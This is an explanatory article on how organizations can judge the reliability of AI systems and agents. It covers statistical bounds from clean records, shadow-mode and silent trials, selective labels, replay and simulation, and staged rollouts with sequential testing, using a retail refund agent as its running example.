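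No number of clean cases can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the retailer's prior belief doesn't cover lower rates. To make that claim, the retailer would need further evidence about the agent's design. It would also need a new calculation for a different measure, such as the expected failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favorable prior for a limit on the failure rate may be too optimistic for other measures.

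### Letting each safe stage justify the next

An organization can approve a system for a short period of use, then count that period as evidence for a longer one, so it rarely has to decide on the system's whole lifetime at once. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call this approach *confidence bootstrapping*.

The calculation is simplest if the system may have no fault of the relevant kind. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability of getting through *n* uses without failure as

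*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀)(1 − *q*)ⁿ,

where *P*₀ is the probability that the software has no such fault and *q* is its failure rate if it does. However large *n* becomes, the result never falls below *P*₀. The second part shrinks with time, and past safe operation gives some assurance that it will not shrink too quickly. A new airliner may make about 1,000 test flights, while its type may eventually make hundreds of millions. The test flights are too few to support a prediction that long, but they may support one for the first six months with a small fleet. Those six months then support a prediction for the next six, with more aircraft.

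Bishop and colleagues calculate how far ahead a clean record reaches, using the least favorable value of *q*. These are the prior probabilities of "no fault" that an organization needs for 95% confidence:

| Length of the next clean stretch, compared with the record | Prior probability of no fault |
|---|---|
| Half as long | 72% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 3 times as long | 90% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
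| 10 times as long | 93% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

Suppose the retailer's database releases only the records of the customer making the request, and its engineers are 92% sure that the agent can't get around this restriction. After 3,000 clean requests, the retailer can be 95% confident that the next 15,000 will also be clean. If they are, its record grows to 18,000, and it can be equally confident about another 90,000. With the uniform prior, the chance of staying clean for five times as many requests as are already on record would be only 1 in 6.

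The look-ahead is a number of cases, so it runs out sooner as use expands. At 100 requests a day, 15,000 requests last 150 days. If the retailer moves all 2,000 daily requests to the agent, the same 15,000 last about a week. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a developer testing cars wants 90% confidence of no accident and can look ahead three times as far as its record. It runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If nothing goes wrong, these 13 vehicle-months support 39 more, which the nine cars will use up in just over four months.

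A prior of 92% for "no fault" is plausible only for something simple, such as a database permission or a fixed payment limit, and not for the language model that decides whether a customer deserves a refund, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. Similarly, Bishop and colleagues say that a self-driving car's simple emergency braking system might be free of dangerous faults, but its driving software would not be. For a complex system, they suggest replacing "no fault" with a very low failure rate. This works for short periods, but the chosen rate eventually limits what we can learn from further operation.

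Under the "no fault" version, a single failure also removes all the confidence, because it proves that a fault exists. Bishop and colleagues consider this the right response early on, when a safe system should have had no accidents yet. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the worst-case prediction to records that include failures. It uses prior probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, so an assessor can continue after a failure with lower confidence.

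### Cases that fail together

All of these calculations assume that cases are independent, but real cases often resemble one another. Suppose the requests all came in groups of ten, such as ten near-identical requests about a faulty kettle, and the agent handled every request in a group well or every one badly. Then 3,000 clean requests would amount to only 300 independent ones, and the retailer could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, but not 1 in 1,000.

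Agents can also make one case depend on another. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes its next *n* tasks without failure, assuming the tasks are independent. The paper excludes agent workflows in which memory or tool use makes one task depend on another. If the refund agent stores a wrong rule in its memory, it may repeat the mistake until somebody deletes the rule.

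Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens when an assessor suspects that cases are linked. In their example, the assessor is 75% sure that the software fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence first rises and then falls. It falls because software that fails once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly fail during a million tests. If it doesn't, the assessor should suspect that the tests are too easy or that the checks miss failures.

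The effect is milder if the software may have no faults at all. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that it has none and sees a 10% chance that outcomes are positively linked. Under their formula, worst-case confidence then levels off at about 87.5%, however long the clean record becomes, so the assessor has to check the tests themselves instead of running more of the same kind. Bishop and colleagues argue that independence can still be an adequate approximation when failures are rare and cases are varied. The retailer can make the independence assumption more realistic by sampling requests across many days, products and customers, and by counting a group of near-identical requests as one.

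### Tests that differ from real use

A failure rate depends on the mix of cases as well as on the system. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore estimates the failure probability of AI agents separately for each type of task, using different priors to give a range of estimates. Only 5% of the retailer's requests are in Spanish, so a record of 3,000 requests without a failure includes about 150 Spanish ones. Those 150 alone rule out only failure rates above 1 in 50. If an advertising campaign raised the Spanish share to half, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1 in 100 without contradicting the record.

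Fraud is harder to allow for because fraudsters adapt their requests to how the agent responds. A wording that tricks it into an undeserved payment might turn up once in 100,000 ordinary requests, but a fraudster who finds it could use it 200 times in an afternoon. The earlier clean record is a poor guide to how often this will happen, so the retailer needs people to try to trick the agent before release.

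### Failures that go unnoticed or unlabeled

A case with no recorded failure may still contain one that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch a share *d* of failures, the probability of a recorded failure is *dp*, and the retailer needs 3/(*dp*) cases with no recorded failure. If they catch half of all disclosures, for example, the retailer needs 6,000 such requests instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. The retailer can estimate *d* by planting known failures among the cases under review. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini note that fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt is now whether the test set-up and its checks can be trusted.

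Some outcomes also don't show whether the system acted correctly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that brakes a self-driving car. The car's safe arrival does not show that it needed to brake, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Similarly, when the refund agent refuses a customer who then gives up, the retailer has to investigate the request to find out whether the refusal was right.

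They mainly study data that record a failure but not its type, which for the monitor is either a false alarm or a missed danger. They compare how much evidence an assessor needs for 95% confidence when considering these types and when ignoring them. The amount is the same if there have been no failures, but it can differ enormously after just one. In one comparison, an assessor who considered the types needed about a thousand times more further evidence than one who ignored them. With weaker prior knowledge, the assessor who considered the types could never regain confidence, while the other still could.

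The type of each failure matters because a good monitor might make only one type of mistake. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors sometimes give false alarms but never miss a danger. One missed danger then points, in the worst case, to a bad monitor, and later successes cannot change that. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure overlooks this possibility and becomes too optimistic, even with a method that is supposed to be cautious. When the types were not recorded, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. Their model does not cover wrong labels or uncertain failure counts, which may be just as common. It is far easier for the retailer to record from the first day whether each mistake was an undeserved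 payment, a wrongful refusal or a disclosure.

### Failures of unequal severity

Counting failures also treats them as equally bad. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures the severity of an agent's failures separately from its average success. Suppose the refund agent makes an ordinary $50 mistake once in 1,000 requests and a $900,000 payout to fraudsters once in a million. At 2,000 requests a day, the ordinary mistakes cost an average of $100 a day and the payouts cost $1,800. A record of 3,000 requests will probably include a few ordinary mistakes and almost certainly no payouts to fraudsters.

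A good agent saves the retailer $1,000 a day by preventing 20 mistakes. The expected loss from large payouts stays below that saving only if they occur in fewer than 1 in 1.8 million requests. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 5.4 million clean requests, or more than seven years. If the payment system caps each loss at $5,000, the rate only has to be under 1 in 10,000, which would take 15 days of clean requests to show.

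Safety engineers have long used the same approach. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection the plant needed had to come from separate safety systems.

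## Shadow mode: running the system without letting it act

The refund agent could build a record of 30,000 requests in 15 days, but if it were deciding them, its mistakes would harm customers and the retailer. In shadow mode, staff still make every decision, so the retailer can collect cases before taking that risk. Medical researchers call this a silent trial, silent evaluation or shadow trial, according to McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

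### How a shadow run works

The retailer sends the agent a copy of each request when it reaches staff. It saves the agent's decision with the time, the software version and the data available to the agent. It hides the decision from staff because an employee who saw it might follow it, and the record would then show agreement that the agent had caused. Once the right answer is known, for example because the warehouse has inspected the returned item, the retailer adds it to the saved decision and compares the two.

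*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that runs models silently at Stanford's hospitals and collects the outcomes they tried to predict. If a model predicts that a patient will be readmitted within 30 days, a second program later looks up whether that happened. The team ran twelve models this way for five weeks. Whenever a clinician ordered one of three kinds of blood test, the models predicted which results would be abnormal. All twelve did worse than they had on stored data, with AUROCs 0.01 to 0.08 lower. The sodium model's AUROC, for instance, fell from 0.79 to 0.71.

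Corbin and colleagues suggest several causes but do not measure how much each contributed. Patients and practices may have changed since the stored data ended in 2021. The researchers had trained the models on a research database several processing steps away from the live one, and the matching between the two was imperfect. Some data that looked available at prediction time was missing in live use. The retailer could easily make this last mistake. Every request in its old files has a warehouse note on the item's condition because somebody eventually filled it in, but that field is blank when a new request arrives.

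The choice of test cases can also hide problems. If the retailer left withdrawn requests out of its stored test set, the agent was never tested on them. A shadow run includes them because nobody can tell in advance which of today's requests a customer will withdraw. It also shows how long the agent takes on a busy Monday. Corbin and colleagues recommend basing the final decision to go live on results from the silent run rather than those from stored data.

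### A model that failed its first silent trial

In the best-documented case, *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some children need surgery for an obstruction. The model was meant to use ultrasound images to tell the two apart, which could spare some children invasive tests and bring others to surgery sooner.

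The original data contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and 187 of the scans were of obstructed kidneys. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of these scans. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients while clinicians treated those patients as usual, without seeing its predictions. This first silent trial covered 523 scans from 150 children. The AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen cut-off the model classed every kidney as obstructed.

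The team considered three possible explanations: the new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61; a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side; and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and running both through the same preparation steps did not remove the difference. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side.

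By then the researchers had used the first trial's data to find the fault, so those scans could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 children.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys detected (sensitivity) | Other kidneys correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
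| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, images also converted to JPEG | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model with age and side | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model with images only | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The last two AUROCs are as good as the original one, but the specificity is not. With age and side included, the model would have flagged about 73 of the 75 scans of obstructed kidneys, along with about 290 of the 636 others, so only one flag in five would have been right. This is partly because the team chose a cut-off to detect 90% of obstructed kidneys, and it detected 97% in the new data. A higher cut-off would probably have produced fewer false alarms but missed more obstructions. A silent trial is a good time to adjust the cut-off, provided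 that the team then tests the new one on further patients.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of scans, because many children had several scans, which Kwong and colleagues treated as independent. The obstructed scans in the second trial came from only 28 children. Sensitivity was above 90% in every subgroup with obstructed kidneys, but the 100% for girls is based on six scans, too few to rule out a true miss rate of 39%.

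Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the differences between the old and new data before the trial could have saved time. That is fair, since comparing file formats takes minutes. But a review limited to the patients would have pointed to age and side, which turned out to matter little.

### What silent trials measure

*The silent trial* is unusually thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent trial. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical truth on site, and the extent of those checks varied widely. Relatively few discussed how people would work with the system.

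The reviewers found no formal guidelines for silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some trials used measures with no clinical value. McCradden, a co-author who leads CANAIRI, an international project writing guidance, would like silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. A mandate would do little good without a standard for checking outcomes, because a hospital could satisfy it by running the software for a month and reporting an AUROC based on poor labels.

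But checking can be impractical when the condition is rare and takes months to confirm. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a shadow run across seven National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Greater Manchester. The software can mark 124 kinds of abnormality, and hospitals must choose which ones move an X-ray to the front of the reporting queue. The software ran unseen on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors in June and July 2024. The team did not trace which of these patients had cancer, and instead measured detection on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer.

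| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers prioritized | Ordinary X-rays prioritized |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32, chosen with clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The last column is the most valuable result of the shadow run, because a set of known cancers could not have shown that the longest list would send more than a third of all X-rays to the front of the queue, where priority would mean little. For the list of 32, Bramley and colleagues also estimate a specificity of 79.1% by assuming that 1% of the patients had a detectable cancer. With 0.5% or 2%, the estimate stays between 78.7% and 79.9%, because nearly all the prioritized X-rays would still belong to people without cancer.

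The detection figures are less certain. The older set included only cancers where the original radiology report had noted an abnormality, so it cannot show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The paper also reports that 99.95% of the X-rays left in the ordinary queue would be free of detectable cancer, but if only 1% of patients have one, a system that never prioritized anybody would score 99%. The team chose the 32 abnormalities using the same data it then used to measure their performance, and the paper's listed affiliations include the software's supplier. Bramley and colleagues call the figures indicative and plan tests elsewhere.

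### Agreement with staff

Without outcomes, an organization can count how often the system agrees with its employees, but that doesn't show how many mistakes the system makes. Suppose the refund agent and the staff disagree on 50 of a day's 2,000 requests, which is 97.5% agreement, and the staff make their usual 40 mistakes. The agent could have made anywhere from 10 to 90 mistakes that day. If all 40 staff mistakes are among the disagreements, the agent is right in those cases and wrong only in the other ten. If none of them are, the agent makes the same 40 mistakes as the staff and 50 of its own.

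Reviewers can find out whether the agent or the staff decides better by checking only the 50 requests on which they disagreed, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. To estimate how many mistakes the agent makes in total, reviewers also need to check a sample of the requests on which the two agreed.

The hydronephrosis trial had a similar problem even though it collected outcomes. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but they acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes. If a child had an unnecessary operation, a model that correctly predicted no obstruction would have been marked wrong.

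### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the staff's decision also determines whether anyone can find out who was right. Suppose the retailer inspects an item only after agreeing to refund it. In 20 of the 50 disputed requests, staff paid and the agent would have refused. The warehouse inspects these items and finds that the agent was right about ten and the staff about the other ten. In the remaining 30, staff refused and the agent would have paid, but the customers keep their items, so the warehouse can't inspect them. Depending on how many of those 30 the agent got right, it could make anywhere from 30 fewer mistakes a day than the staff to 30 more. A longer run would not narrow that range, because the items from refused requests would still go uninspected.

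This is the *selective labels* problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017, and notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem, verification bias. The usual example is bail. A court wants to know whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial, but it can't find out if the judge keeps the defendant in jail (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025).

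Let *Y* = 1 mean that a refund request is honest, *X* be the agent's data about it, and *D* = 1 mean that staff paid it. The retailer wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability that a request with these features is honest. It uses its inspections to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the same probability among requests that staff paid. The two differ if staff notice something that isn't in the agent's data, such as a doctored photograph.

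How much this matters depends on where the organization will use the system. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that look for structural heart disease in an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Only an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much, can confirm the disease, so the hospital can check the model only on patients whose doctors ordered one. Those results are relevant if the hospital will use the model on similar patients, but they can mislead if it will screen everyone who has an electrocardiogram. Suppose the model detects 80% of cases and correctly clears 90% of people without the disease. If 30% of the patients sent for an echocardiogram have the disease, 77% of the model's alarms in that group are correct. If the model screens all patients with an electrocardiogram and only 5% have the disease, 30% of its alarms are correct. The Stanford blood-test models avoided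 this problem because each made its prediction just after a clinician ordered the test, and the laboratory then supplied the answer.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling some gaps with the experts' decisions where the experts are very consistent. This is reasonable if consistent experts are usually right, but it cannot reveal a mistake they all share, such as refusing every customer without a paper receipt when company policy accepts a bank statement.

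The retailer can get better evidence by paying a random tenth of the 30 daily disputed refusals and inspecting the items. At $50 each, three payments a day would cost at most $150 a day. Six weeks would produce 126 outcomes, enough to estimate the share of honest customers among the disputed refusals to within about nine percentage points. The run would no longer be completely silent, because the agent's output would influence who receives money, but the retailer would choose the amount at risk.

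### People who never see the output

Even with perfect outcome data, a shadow run measures only the system itself. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development and found problems including extra work, poor fit with clinicians' routines, and signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. A shadow run can't reveal these problems because clinicians don't see the output.

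Suppose the agent gets 20 of 2,000 requests wrong in the shadow run, and the retailer then lets it suggest decisions for employees to confirm. If they catch half of its mistakes, ten reach customers. If they confirm everything without reading, all 20 do. If they catch half but also overturn 1% of its correct suggestions, about 30 wrong decisions reach customers. The shadow results would be identical in all three cases. The retailer could learn more by giving employees a batch of old requests with suggestions attached, some of them deliberately wrong, and counting how many they correct.

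Using the system can also affect cases that it handles correctly. Moving some X-rays to the front of a queue pushes others back, and Bramley and colleagues note that the delay could harm patients with other conditions. Shadow mode can't show this effect because it leaves the queue unchanged. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat introducing an AI system as an intervention, like a new treatment. A silent trial can prepare for a test of whether the system causes patients' health to improve, but it can't answer that question.

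### When an agent would have acted differently

Shadow mode is harder to use when the agent handles a whole exchange instead of making one decision per request. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The employee asks for a photograph, while the agent in shadow mode would have offered a replacement. The customer sends the photograph, and the rest of the conversation follows from a question the agent did not ask. Nobody knows whether the customer would have accepted a new kettle.

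The retailer can end the comparison at the first step where the agent and the employee differ. But if the agent chooses the same step as the employee 90% of the time, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of ten-step conversations will reach the end without a difference, and in those conversations using the agent would have changed nothing. Alternatively, the retailer can put the agent back on the employee's path after each difference and ask for its next step. This yields more data, but only about situations that employees got into, so it doesn't show how the agent would deal with the results of its own mistakes.

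Developers of self-driving cars have long faced the same difficulty. In an *open-loop* test, the software plans a path, which developers compare with a recorded human drive. In a *closed-loop* test, the software drives, usually in a simulator, and has to continue from wherever it ends up. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) scores several planning programs out of 100 on both tests. One scored 86 for imitating the human driver but only 50 to 54 when it drove. Another scored 42 for imitation and 92 to 93 when it drove. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that software that copies human drivers compounds its errors once it leaves the situations those drivers were in.

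With a better measure, results on recorded drives can predict driving performance more closely. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for systems tested both on recorded drives and while driving. Across seven systems, distance from the human path was only weakly related to driving performance, with a rank correlation of −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Across eight systems, a score based on the simulated consequences of the planned path, such as collisions and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance. Even so, the system with the best collision score came third on the recorded drives and fifth when driving, because it was too slow.

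An agent that operates computer programs can match a person's recorded actions more often and still succeed less often. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example with three possible actions: the one the person took, another that would also work, and one that fails. The first version of an agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so it matches the recording 20% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time. A second version, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, matches twice as often but succeeds only half the time, so a team that chose by match rate would release the worse version.

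Recordings can also make an agent look worse than it is. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same agent consistently completed more tasks live, where it could recover from a different step, than against recordings, where a single different step counted as failure. *OpenCUA* (2025) partly addressed this by listing several acceptable actions for each step. Scores on its recorded tasks then correlated with live success, at least when agents had no more than 15 steps. For the refund agent, reviewers could likewise judge whether each proposed step was acceptable instead of whether an employee had taken it.

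### What replay and simulation can repair

A *replay* gives a new system the start of a past case and lets it produce the next step. OpenAI has tested this on its chat models. OpenAI says its researchers take recent conversations, remove the older model's reply and have the new model write one. They count undesired replies to forecast how often these will occur after release, then check the forecast against real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the test covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations.

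*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for one model, GPT-5.4, the replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among kinds of undesired behavior whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. The method works partly because the model writes only one reply, which follows a real conversation, and the test ends before the user has to react. The researchers describe agents that use tools as the hardest case, because realistic behavior then depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and network services. For example, a replayed refund agent might ask for an order record as it stood in March, when the database holds only today's version.

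Simulation goes further by generating the reactions. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents on customers played by a language model, with made-up results from the agents' tools. They compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent already in use. The simulated scores ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, though four versions are far too few to establish how reliable the method is.

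The simulated customers also wrote too much. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, but in 22% of simulated ones. An agent that copes well with long explanations may do worse with a customer who types only "card late??". The simulation also doesn't test the bank's actual systems, including their delays and the lasting effects of an action. The retailer could test some of this with a copy of its payment system and fictitious accounts, but it would still be guessing how customers and fraudsters respond.

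Nubank uses the simulation to choose which candidates to test live. It tried 29 configurations of models and settings in over 16,000 simulated conversations, which also exposed failed tool calls before they could affect customers. In the live A/B test, the chosen model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. An earlier version, also developed with the simulator, had raised that share by 4.9 points over the agent it replaced. These results show that the process produced better agents, but not how many good candidates the simulation rejected, because Nubank tested only the simulation's top candidates on real customers.

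## Staged rollout: widening exposure step by step

The refund agent's mistakes harm real customers, unlike simulated ones, but the retailer can limit the harm by giving the agent only a few real requests at first. In a *staged rollout*, an organization releases a system to a growing share of users or cases and checks the results before each increase. Engineers often call the small first stage a *canary* release.

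*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from the ride-hailing company Uber. In the paper's example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20% and 50%, and on the fifth day to everyone. At each stage before the last, an equally large control group keeps the old version. Software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as successful logins, orders and app crashes. If a measure gets significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can switch the feature off.

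At the 1% stage, the analysis compares users of the new version with a control group of the same size and leaves out the other 98% of users, who also keep the old version. Leaving them out prevents a misleading result known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose that on Monday the refund agent handles 20 requests and staff handle the other 1,980, and both get 2% wrong. On Tuesday, a harder day, they handle 1,000 each and both get 4% wrong. Over the two days combined, the agent's mistake rate is 4.0% and the staff's is 2.7%, although they did equally well on each day. If the control group were 20 staff requests on Monday and 1,000 on Tuesday, the combined rates would match.

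An ordinary A/B test shows whether a new version is better, usually in a single stage with a fixed end date and measures tied to the feature's purpose. A staged rollout checks whether the new version is causing harm, so a feature that achieves nothing can pass. The retailer needs to know both. Its six-week pilot, in which the agent and staff each handle 100 requests a day, is an A/B test at the 5% stage. The 1% stage before it and the 20% and 50% stages after it are meant to catch harm.

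### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the retailer checks the data once. The measured difference between two identical groups drifts up and down by chance, so each extra check makes it more likely that the retailer will catch a high point and mistake it for a real effect. If it stops at the first significant result, it won't see the difference shrink again.

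*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) simulated 100 comparisons between identical groups, testing after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons, while a test designed for repeated looks raised none. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found false alarms in about 35% of runs of a simulated survey experiment by the time 2,500 people had responded. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that if ordinary tests are repeated as data accumulate without limit, the false-alarm rate reaches 100%.

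False alarms delay good releases, and developers who keep searching for faults that don't exist may stop trusting the alerts. Checking only once, at the end, would avoid this but leave customers exposed to a bad system until then.

### A test that allows continuous checking

Uber uses the *mixture sequential probability ratio test*, which Johari and colleagues adapted to A/B testing. It calculates how many times more likely the data would be if the groups really differed than if they didn't. Since the size of any real difference is unknown, the test averages this ratio over many possible sizes, giving more weight to small ones.

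The ratio starts at 1, and if there is no difference, its expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs. The ratio is also never negative, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, since a higher chance would push the expected value above 1. Raising an alert only when the ratio reaches 20 therefore limits the false-alarm rate to 5% across all checks combined.

The same test gives a confidence interval that the retailer can check at any time:

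*a* − *s* ± √{ [*V*(*V* + τ)/τ] × [−2 ln α − ln(*V*/(*V* + τ))] }

*a* is the average result in the treatment group, such as the agent's mistake rate, and *s* is the same average in the control group. *V* is the variance of the difference between them, which shrinks as data accumulate. α is the accepted false-alarm rate. The test averages over possible differences with variance τ, and it works fastest when τ is close to the square of the true difference.

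Suppose the retailer spends a day at each of the first four stages, so the agent and the control group handle 1,520 requests each. It sets α at 0.05 and τ at 0.02², to look for differences of about two percentage points. The agent gets 61 requests wrong and staff get 30 wrong. The sequential interval puts the agent's mistake rate 0.2 to 3.9 points above that of staff, which excludes zero and triggers an alert. An ordinary interval would be narrower, from 0.8 to 3.2 points, but valid only if the retailer checked the results once. At the end of the 20% stage, when the agent had made 21 mistakes and staff had made 10, the sequential interval still included zero. An agent that doubled the mistake rate would have reached half the customers before the alert and made 31 extra mistakes, costing $1,550.

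The guarantee requires τ to be fixed in advance, but Zhao and colleagues derive it from the sample variance. If they update it as data arrive, the alert threshold stays at about 3.1 standard errors, and a test that ran forever would eventually raise a false alarm. In their own trials, which lasted only days with hourly checks of the data, the false-alarm rate was between 1% and 4%.

Continuous checking can also take more data. Johari and colleagues compared sequential tests, which allow continuous checking, with ordinary tests on over 40,000 past experiments from a commercial testing platform. The sequential test sometimes needed two to three times as many observations as an ordinary test planned with an exact guess of the effect size. But when the guess was off by 30% or 50%, which is common, the sequential test was usually much quicker. Adobe's testing platform uses a related method, which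 Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

The formula assumes independent observations, but one customer may send many similar requests. If each customer sent ten nearly identical ones, the interval should be about three times wider. Uber corrects for this with a *delete-a-group jackknife*. It randomly divides the users in each group into *R* parts, for example ten, and recalculates the average with each part left out in turn. The variance of a group's average is then

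[(*R* − 1)/*R*] × Σ(*x̄*₍ᵣ₎ − *x̄*)²,

where *x̄* is the average for everyone and *x̄*₍ᵣ₎ is the average without part *r*. Adding the results for the two groups gives *V*. If a few heavy users drive the result, leaving them out changes the average a lot, and the interval widens. In Uber's comparison on real data, the uncorrected test raised too many false alarms, while the jackknife kept them below 5%. Two other corrections worked about as well, but they required Uber to store every event instead of totals for each part.

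Averages can also miss harm to a minority. At Netflix, Lindon and colleagues monitor the delay between pressing play and the start of a video. A new version could leave the average unchanged but make the longest delays longer, so their test compares the whole distribution. It detected one faulty release after 65 seconds and another after 11, while Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The retailer can't react that quickly, since it may have to wait a week for a returned item before it knows whether a decision was right. Until then it has to monitor cruder measures that are available sooner, such as the share of requests refused or the average payment.

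### When to move to the next stage

The absence of an alert may only mean there is too little data, so Uber needs a separate rule for expanding the release. Zhao and colleagues compare three such rules.

A *time-based* rule widens exposure on a schedule, such as one day per stage, as long as there is no alert. It is easy to understand but does not account for how much evidence has accumulated.

Under a *power-based* rule, the release expands to the number of users needed to detect a difference that the developers consider important. Uber's formula gives about 1,830 requests per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistakes from 2% to 4%. Collecting them would take three months at the 1% stage but two days at 50%. If the difference observed so far is larger than the one the developers specified, fewer users are needed to confirm it, so the release expands by less.

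A *risk-based* rule limits the probability of a large total loss. If *C* is the largest acceptable number of extra mistakes, *m* the agent's estimated excess mistake rate and *s*ₘ the standard deviation of that estimate, then a 10% risk limit allows the agent to handle a total of

*N* = *C* / (*m* + 1.28*s*ₘ) requests.

Suppose the retailer accepts a 10% chance of more than 20 extra mistakes. After the 1% and 5% stages, the agent and the control group have each handled 120 requests. If both have a mistake rate of about 2%, the rule allows roughly 740 more requests. If the agent has made five mistakes and staff have made two, the rule allows only 260. This calculation uses only the pilot data, whereas Uber's trials began with a prior that assumed the feature was harmful.

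To test the rules, Zhao and colleagues took a week of data from a harmless release and randomly divided the users into two groups, 200 times for each rule. They then repeated this with the treatment group's results artificially worsened by an average of 5%.

| Rule | Hours to detect the harmful version | Hours to full release of the harmless version | Harmful trials that exceeded the loss limit |
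|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based: 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

Every rule caught at least 97% of the harmful versions. The risk-based rule was the fastest at both widening and reducing exposure, and only the quicker schedule was clearly worse at limiting losses. But in a second set of trials on fully simulated data, the slow schedule exceeded the limit 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the risk-based rule, which is designed to use its full 10% risk allowance to go faster. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a schedule, which they consider safe enough for most business cases, and switching to another rule if it proves inadequate.

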